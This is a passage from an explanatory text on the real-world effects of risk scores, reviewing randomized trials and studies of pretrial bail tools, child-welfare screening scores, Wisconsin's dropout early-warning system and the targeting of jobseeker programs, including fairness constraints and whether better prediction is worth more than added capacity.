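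In the actual data, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. Rates of the other mistake, a signature bond followed by a new arrest, generally did not differ significantly. Which was better overall depends on how bad each mistake is. The researchers tried treating one unnecessary cash bail as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new arrest. The judge was clearly better when that ratio was at least 1.78. Below that, neither was clearly better.

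Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model much weaker than today's, to decide each case from the PSA's inputs. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. A stronger model might do better, but it would still lack what the judge learned from the police account and the lawyers.

The researchers then looked for cases in which the judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found was to show it only if both ratings were fairly high and the PSA had flagged a risk of violence. Following this rule would prevent about one mistake in every 100 cases.

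### Differences by race and sex

Imai and colleagues also published decisions by race and sex, from which we can calculate how often each group got a signature bond.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79% | 84% |
| Men | 74% | 72% |
| White men | 76% | 73% |
| Non-white men | 71% | 70% |

The gap between women and men grew from about 5 points to 12, while the gap between white and non-white men hardly changed. Imai and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared people with the same estimated potential outcomes. This comparison tests principal fairness, one of the criteria discussed for college admissions.

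A wider gap between the sexes could be an improvement if the women who benefited were safe to release. But the score seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk, so it probably did not help the judge tell safer women from riskier ones. Among men, there were signs that it led to stricter decisions mainly for those at risk of violent crime, which is closer to the tool's purpose. The sample included only 400 women, so the results for women are especially uncertain.

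### Why outcomes did not change

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, summarize the final results from the whole trial, with two years of follow-up. Showing judges the score moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people rated 5 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the judge had the score, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. Most of the difference was cash bail of $500 or less.

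Yet 28 percent of people were arrested again with the score and 27 percent without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. Danser and colleagues conclude that the score did no harm, but some people rated 5 presumably had to find bail money that the judge would not otherwise have demanded, with no measurable benefit to anyone.

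They offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. Cash bail may also rarely affect behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail. If that holds for people rated 5, moving 13 of every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent fewer than one of them from misbehaving. Even a perfect prediction would then be of little use to a judge setting bail, because the choice would change so few people's behavior.

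In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose scores that account for how much a decision would change a person's risk. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 percent risk of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10 percent and leave the second's unchanged. Both get the same risk score. If we count the harm of a new arrest as 1 and the harm of imposing bail as 0.2, bail is worthwhile only for the first defendant, for whom it reduces expected harm by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

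The method can also count demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway as a separate wrong. If 60 percent of people like this defendant would have done so, and each unnecessary demand adds a loss of 0.2, the total loss rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, and bail is no longer worthwhile. The method requires an estimate of each person's risk under every possible decision, which is much harder to get than a single risk score.

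The paper uses data from a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases. Judges there made their first decision from files alone, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the PSA recommended. They imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases without the score and 46.1 percent with it. As in Dane County, judges agreed with the PSA about six percentage points more often when they saw it. Because the Utah judges had been harsher than the PSA, this made their decisions more lenient overall, raising the share of people released without cash bail from about 18 to 24 percent.

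### When judges return to old habits

Before-and-after studies suggest that the effect of a new score can fade. The Intercept (2020) describes research by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, where the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points when the state made risk assessment mandatory. By early 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

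The effect was even shorter in a large Texas county that introduced risk assessment overnight. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but the drop lasted no more than two months. A trial that followed decisions for only the first few weeks would have overstated the lasting effect.

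Comparisons over time are also easy to misread, because courts often change several things at once. Detention fell dramatically in New Jersey after it adopted risk assessment but rose in Lucas County, Ohio, according to an opinion article in The Hill. Liu, Raji and colleagues warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms accompanying them.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares Kentucky cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Kentucky's tool added up points for facts about the defendant. In a version described by the Minneapolis Fed, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

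The recommendation itself had this effect, separate from the information in the score. Albright attributes this to recommendations protecting judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release. A court could therefore change decisions by rewording its advice, without changing the model.

Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Suppose judges would release 50 of 100 low-risk defendants in each group without bail if they saw no recommendations, but release 70 white defendants and 60 Black defendants when they see them. Both groups are better off, but there is now a ten-point racial gap. An audit of the scores would not detect the gap, because it comes from the judges' decisions. Dropping the recommendations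 would close it, but 30 fewer people would be released without bail. It would be better to find out why judges override the advice more often for Black defendants.

*Judging Risk* also found that judges in Virginia vary widely in their use of risk scores at sentencing and are divided over risk assessment, even though others have held up the state's tool as a national model. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that risk scores had little effect on incarceration and that there were large differences between judges. Two defendants with the same score may be treated very differently depending on the judge, and comparing group averages would not reveal this.

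### Risk scores in child protection

Child protection workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. If they miss a dangerous home, a child may be hurt, but an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong.

Trials in child welfare have had more encouraging results than those in courts. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose which of 4,681 cases teams could assess using a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than others when teams didn't have the score, and giving teams access to it roughly halved these gaps. It also made teams less likely to investigate Black children disproportionately.

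In a second trial, supervisors in Northampton County received scores for a randomly chosen share of 4,752 referrals. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, found that the score led to more foster care and services for the children at highest risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial gaps widened. The drop in reports is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that children were better off. Children in foster care may be reported less often because they no longer live with their parents, and removal can itself harm them.

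*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk scoring tools reduced confirmed cases of maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 percent. The decrease was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. Agencies may have made fewer unwarranted interventions, or they may have overlooked some real maltreatment. The number of confirmed cases would fall either way, so it doesn't show which happened.

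### What caseworkers said about the scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20, based on 460 facts from past records. These teams formed their own view before looking up the score.

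Teams accepted the score without question when it matched their view and ignored it when it fell in the middle of the scale. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed how likely children with each score were to be removed from home, but the teams never discussed these percentages. They would have helped, because the scale is easy to misread. A score of 8 looks close to the middle, but it meant less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, while a score of 20 meant 35 percent. The teams could have used the percentages to set a level of risk that justified an investigation, but none did so.

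When the score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually explained it away. They said the tool relied too heavily on a family's past, gave too much weight to things like alcohol, or did not include the circumstances. They were partly right, because the tool did not use the current report and so could not account for a new injury or a recent divorce. But some caseworkers also assumed that parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use, had raised a score.

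Only two high scores changed a decision, and both times the team had planned to close the case. In one, a score of 16 led a caseworker to take uncertain evidence of physical abuse more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 prompted the team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family.

Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the score and the decision to investigate, which they take as confirmation that scores rarely changed anyone's mind. But if caseworkers' own judgments of risk had matched the scores, there would have been a link even if nobody had looked at the score. The lack of a link may instead mean that caseworkers were asking whether the report described a danger now, while the tool used a family's history to predict removal over two years. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate link.

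The meetings took place in one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Even so, the meetings show whether staff distrusted the score, misread it or already agreed with it, which a trial that finds no effect cannot show. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. Clearer percentages might help staff who misread the scale, but not those who think the tool omits the most important facts.

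### Whether to detain people on predictions at all

The discussion so far assumes that a court may jail people for what they might do. A tool could pass a fairness audit and improve results in an experimental trial, and still help a court jail people whom the law presumes innocent. Of every 100 defendants with a 30 percent risk of a new arrest, about 70 would not be arrested again, and some critics think no gain in safety entitles the state to lock them up. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite work that rejects using predictions this way to make important decisions about individuals.

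The usual reply is that judges without a score make the prediction themselves. Wisconsin law directs judges to consider the risks of missed court dates and new crimes, whether or not they have a risk score. Liu, Raji and colleagues call the judge's own discretion the "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning what the institution would do without the model. A judge's private estimate may be less accurate or more biased than a score, and it is harder to inspect. Judges in California continued to predict who was dangerous after voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with risk assessment.

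This is a good reply to someone who wants to ban the score and change nothing else, but it is weaker against someone who wants courts to detain far fewer people, because a judge's unaided prediction is then not the only alternative to the score. A legislature could, for example, forbid detention for minor charges or require proof of a specific threat. The Dane County results also weaken the reply, since they do not show that the score was better than the judge. A score can also make detention look more scientific, and so more acceptable, than a judge's hunch would.

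Some defenders of risk assessment accept moral limits on its use. Slobogin (2021) proposes that each convicted offender receive a sentence range based on what they deserve, and that parole boards use risk to decide how long the person serves within that range. Defendants awaiting trial have not been convicted, so there is no deserved punishment to set the range. A similar limit on pretrial detention would need another basis.

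Trials can test whether jailing people on a prediction protects the public, though they cannot settle whether people have a right not to be jailed that way. Suppose bail changes the behavior of 5 of every 100 people arrested, as Danser and colleagues estimate, and about 70 would stay out of trouble with or without it. Demanding bail from all 100 would then burden 14 people unnecessarily for each one it deterred. A good score could improve that ratio, but the PSA did not noticeably improve it in Dane County. From the early data, Imai and colleagues concluded that a signature bond was best for the vast majority of defendants unless a new crime or missed court date was much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. They suggested that detention itself, with or without the PSA, might be too severe. People who object to detention on principle and people who judge it by its results may therefore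 agree that this court should demand cash bail less often.

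## School dropout warnings and job-seeker support: accurate predictions and uncertain benefit

Schools and employment offices use risk scores to decide whom to help, while courts mostly use them to decide whom to restrict. A false alarm does less harm when the decision is about help, because a student who would have graduated anyway just gets unnecessary tutoring. But help is limited, and giving it to someone who gains nothing can leave someone else without it.

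### Wisconsin's warning system

About 90 percent of high school students in Wisconsin graduate on time, one of the highest rates in the United States. But in 2019–20 the rate was over 94 percent for White students and 75 percent for Black students. In 2012 the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to raise graduation rates and reduce such disparities. Each year it estimates the chance of on-time graduation for every public school student in grades 5 to 8. It uses more than 40 facts, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, race, family income and the make-up of the student's school.

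DEWS labels about 11 percent of students high risk, 6 percent moderate risk and the rest low risk. High school counselors use the labels mainly to decide which new ninth graders to look at first. The department recommends starting with the high-risk group but doesn't require it, and the help that follows differs between schools.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students with what happened to them. DEWS sorted students well. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk group. A randomly chosen graduate had a better score than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80 percent of the time.

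### What an audit would have found

A fairness audit would have found that the scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating, and that the error was larger for White students. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80 percent, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. Both scores are low enough for the high-risk label, but a counselor who starts with the lowest scores would reach the White students first, even though the two groups need help equally. The audit would probably have found different error rates as well, because graduation rates differ so much between groups.

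The auditor could have recommended recalibrating the scores for each group, and Perdomo and colleagues also want such disparities fixed. Recalibration would rank students more fairly, but it would not show whether being prioritized helped them.

Error rates can also mislead about whether the warnings help students because, as with the court's support program, effective help makes accurate warnings look wrong. If 20 flagged students graduate only because they received help, the auditor counts 20 more false alarms.

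### Students on either side of the cutoff

To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above and just below the cutoff for the high-risk label. DEWS adds a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to a student's score and applies the label if the result is below 0.785. Students with results of 0.784 and 0.786 are nearly identical, but only the first gets the label, so near the cutoff the label is assigned almost at random.

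Comparing average graduation rates would slightly understate any benefit of the label, because students with lower scores tend to graduate less often anyway. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line to graduation rates on each side of the cutoff and measured the gap between the lines at that point. If the line for moderate-risk students reached 84 percent there and the line for high-risk students reached 89 percent, the estimated effect of the label would be 5 percentage points.

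The main analysis covered 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff, all from districts that logged in to DEWS at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label, compared with the low-risk label, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

These intervals are consistent with very different effects. DEWS labels roughly 7,000 students in each grade as high-risk. If the effect near the cutoff applied to all of them, the label could lead to anywhere from about 140 fewer graduates to 830 more, with a best estimate of about 340 more. An effect of 4.8 points would be surprisingly large for a label, since it is about the difference in graduation rate between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

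The estimate falls to 2.4 points if the analysis includes students up to 0.02 from the cutoff, and rises to 5.7 points if it includes only those within 0.005. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate for girls alone is almost exactly zero, but it is very imprecise because it is based on only 782 students.

The design depends on students near the cutoff being alike except for the label, and the data support this. Scores did not bunch on one side of the cutoff, and attendance, race and family income were similar on both sides. But the result may not apply to students with much lower scores, who might gain more or less from help. The comparison would also miss a benefit if counselors used the scores instead of the labels, because students just above and just below the cutoff would then get the same treatment.

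Randomized trials of other warning systems have had mixed results. In a trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a six-year trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising program raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. That trial tested advising, whereas DEWS provides a prediction and leaves each school to help its students.

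### Warning about schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about a student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They then looked at the 11 percent of about 40,000 other students whom each model rated most at risk.

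| | Model with individual data | Model with school and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Average test scores, in standard deviations below the mean | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The individual model identified students at somewhat higher risk. But if help raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to either group of 4,400 students produces 220 more graduates. The extra accuracy doesn't increase that number, because neither group contains many students who were almost certain to graduate anyway.

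This argument assumes that help raises the on-time graduation rate by the same number of percentage points in both groups. If help instead works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate on time, it would produce about 215 more graduates in the first group and 176 in the second, so individual data would be useful. But the second group has better attendance and test scores, so its students may be closer to graduating and easier to help. The study doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which of these is true.

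School-level predictions work well in Wisconsin because its districts are so segregated by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. A warning about a whole school can also lead to help that can't be given to one student alone, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

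School-level targeting overlooks struggling students in good schools. About 10 percent of the students in the test were not flagged by the school-level model, even though the individual model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals beats choosing whole units, such as schools, only if the units are fairly equal and the budget is large. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying their Wisconsin findings to places such as New York City.

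### Risk and benefit

Early warning systems rank students by their risk of dropping out, on the assumption that those at highest risk should get help first. But suppose help would lower one student's risk from 80 to 78 percent and another's from 40 to 25 percent. If a program has 100 places and there are 100 students of each kind, giving the places to the higher-risk students would prevent 2 dropouts, while giving them to the students who benefit more would prevent 15.

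Giving court rides to the clients who gain most per dollar is an example of choosing by benefit. Choosing this way requires an estimate of what would happen to each person with and without help. Risk is much easier to estimate, because a school can learn it from records made before the program existed.

Ranking by risk can still be the right choice. If help removes a quarter of everyone's risk, the student at 80 percent gains 20 points and the student at 40 percent gains 10, so ranking by risk gives the same order as ranking by gain. The same is true of diabetes screening, because the chance that a test finds the disease is the patient's risk. If everyone gains about the same, ranking by risk doesn't reduce the total benefit, and it favors the people who are worse off. If nobody has good evidence on who gains, risk may be the best available guide.

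A school could also rank by risk because it gives priority to the students in greatest danger, but in the first example it would have to value preventing a dropout among high-risk students at least 7.5 times as much as preventing one among the others. Some people may believe that those in greatest need have a claim to help however little it does for them, which is a reason to rank by risk that doesn't depend on results.

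Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the two approaches using five randomized trials. The trials covered grants to very poor households in India, job training, small kindergarten classes, acupuncture for headaches, and licorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. The job training trial showed no visible relationship between risk and benefit.

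The researchers also predicted each person's benefit using only the data a program would have. Small classes were then the only case in which choosing people by predicted benefit was clearly better than choosing them by risk. In the trials of grants and licorice, choosing by risk did at least as well, even with no extra weight given to high-risk people. The models had too little information to predict who would gain.

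The researchers then simulated a much better model by giving it partial information about what had happened to each person. With this model, choosing people by benefit clearly outperformed choosing them by risk in all five trials. It usually remained better unless someone at the 75th percentile of risk was given at least 4.5 times as much weight as someone at the 25th. No real program could have such a model. The simulation may also overstate the gain, because people who happened to do well after treatment look like people the treatment helped. Still, the result suggests that better data on benefits could be worth collecting.

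### Parity and the gender gap in unemployment

Employment offices also have to choose whether to prioritize people by risk or by expected benefit, and European offices have chosen differently. In Flanders, Belgium, caseworkers first contact the jobseekers most likely to stay unemployed for a long time. Austria's employment service proposed concentrating support on people with middling prospects. It guessed from people's predicted prospects that expensive programs would do little for those whose prospects were very good or very bad.

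*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) simulated both policies with Swiss records from 2003. It also tested how requiring the risk scores to satisfy a parity constraint would affect the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men. In the test data of 32,148 people, 43.6 percent of women and 39.7 percent of men were unemployed for at least another year, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

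The simulation predicts the rate of long-term unemployment in each group under a new policy. Let Y be 1 for a person who becomes long-term unemployed and 0 otherwise, let a be the group, x the person's other recorded traits and d the program they attend, if any. The predicted rate is

P_new(Y = 1 | a) = Σ P_old(Y = 1 | a, x, d) × P_old(x | a) × P_new(d | a, x),

where the sum runs over every combination of traits and programs. The first two terms come from existing records, and the last comes from the proposed policy.

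For example, suppose half the women at an office have a 60 percent risk without a course and a 40 percent risk with it. The other half have a 30 percent risk without it and a 25 percent risk with it. If the office gives the course only to everyone in the first half, the predicted rate for women is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 percent. If it gives the course to a random half of all the women, the predicted rate is 38.75 percent.

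Like the pretrial estimates, the method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both past choices and people's prospects, and that some similar people have already attended each program. It also assumes that a program works equally well for similar people no matter how many attend, and that the mix of people who become unemployed stays the same.

Zezulka and Genin estimated each program's effect on each person with the same doubly robust method as in the pretrial example. On average, vocational training and computer courses each lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points, and language courses lowered it by 5. Job search programs raised it by about 3 points and employment programs by about 2, but the effects varied widely from person to person. The table shows the results when the office starts with the people at highest risk and gives each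 the best program that still has room.

| | Women | Men | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rates | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 | 41.4% |
| Current places, no constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 | 38.6% |
| Current places, demographic parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 | 38.6% |
| Current places, equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 | 38.6% |
| Five times the places, no constraint | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 | 34.6% |
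| Five times the places, demographic parity | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 | 34.5% |
| Five times the places, equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 | 34.5% |

Without a constraint, the model correctly gives women higher risk scores on average, so more of them get places in the good programs. Both constraints bring women's scores closer to men's, which understates women's risk and moves places from women to men. As a result, the gap between women and men is wider than it would be without either constraint.

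The study's abstract also claims that the constraints undermine efforts to lower overall unemployment, but the results do not show this. With the constraints, the overall rate is the same at the current number of places and 0.1 percentage points lower with five times as many. The constraints do, however, shift help toward the group that was already better off.

### Why the programs matter

The effect of parity depends on which program people get once they are selected. If the office assigns programs at random, the gap with the current number of places is 3.6 points without a constraint and 4.0 under equal opportunity. With five times as many places, the gaps are 2.2 and 3.1 points. The constraint then widens the gap by less than half as much as when everyone gets the best available program, because about 70 percent of the places are in job search programs, which do more harm than good on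 average.

If job search were the only program, being first in line would usually be a disadvantage, so a parity constraint that moved places from women to men would tend to narrow the gap. An auditor who saw only the risk scores could not tell whether being first in line helped or hurt people.

The simulation also does not support the Austrian argument. With the best available programs, prioritizing people at middling risk leads to the same overall long-term unemployment rate as prioritizing those at highest risk, 38.6 percent, and a slightly wider gender gap of 3.4 points. Matching people to programs matters more than either who gets priority or the parity rule. It lowers overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points compared with random assignment, and by 3.7 points when there are five times as many places.

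These gains are probably overestimated. The simulation assigns each person the program with the best estimated effect and then counts that estimate as the result, so it tends to select programs whose effects were overestimated. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in these estimates. The results for larger programs are especially doubtful, because a course may help its graduates partly by getting them jobs that other applicants would have had, and each graduate would gain less if five times as many people took it.

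An office also has to persuade its staff to use such estimates. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a large trial that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the program with the greatest estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, much as the child protection teams in Colorado explained away scores they disagreed with. Liu, Raji and colleagues therefore argue for treating a new model as a change to a whole program, with costs for data, staff and maintenance, and comparing its results with what the same money could do elsewhere.

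### Better predictions or more places

An alternative to improving prediction is to help more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) introduced the prediction-access ratio to compare the two options. It divides the gain from a small increase in capacity by the gain from an equally small increase in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. A ratio of 2 means an extra percentage point of capacity does twice as much good as an extra point of R². In the paper's basic model, improving prediction becomes less valuable relative to adding capacity as places become scarcer.

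Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, applied the ratio to 274,515 German jobseekers. They wanted to find the roughly 15 percent who would be unemployed for more than a year. Their model had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. The model would find 28 percent of those at risk if the office could look closely at 10 percent of jobseekers, and 56 percent if it could look closely at 25 percent.

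A perfect model could find two thirds of the people at risk with the smaller capacity, but nobody knows how to build one. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that, for realistic improvements, expanding capacity usually helps more than improving the model. In their theoretical model, the ratio is at least 1 whenever R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3 and 50 percent of people are at risk, and the office can screen no more people than are at risk.

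Better prediction matters most for offices that now choose people at random, where even a crude model helps a lot, and for offices that have a nearly perfect model and just enough capacity for everyone at risk. Most offices are somewhere in between, where better prediction matters less. They may also not need a complicated model, since a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the people at risk.

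Cost can change which option is better. Adding capacity is better if an extra point of capacity costs less than the ratio multiplied by the price of an extra point of R². If the ratio is 2 and a point of R² costs €200,000, an office does better to add capacity when a point of capacity costs less than €400,000, and to improve the model when it costs more. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) extends the comparison to more choices in program design.

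Scarcity also affects how unequal a ranking looks. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, prove that strict ranking can make the ratio between two groups' chances of getting help arbitrarily large as places run out. Suppose 100 people in group X and 100 in group Y need housing, and places go to those in greatest need. The 20 people in greatest need include 19 from X and 1 from Y, and the next 80 include 51 from X and 29 from Y. With 100 places, 70 percent of X and 30 percent of Y get housing. With 20 places, 19 percent of X and 1 percent of Y do. Cutting the number of places narrows the gap between the groups from 40 percentage points to 18, but raises the ratio of their chances from about 2.3 to 19.

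An agency can avoid this by reserving a fixed share of places for each level of need. The ratio between the groups then stays the same as places run out, as long as no level has more places than people. But some places then go to people in less need while people in greater need go without. Moon and Guha argue that large ratios can make people feel the system is unfair, which is harmful if it makes them stop asking for help. Adding places reduces both problems, but a more accurate ranking may not reduce either.

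More capacity is only as useful as the help it provides, but Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count only the people an office finds, and assume that finding someone who is not at risk does no harm. Perdomo and colleagues think the main obstacle in Wisconsin is that schools lack help that reliably changes what happens to students, though they already have several ways to identify the students who need it.
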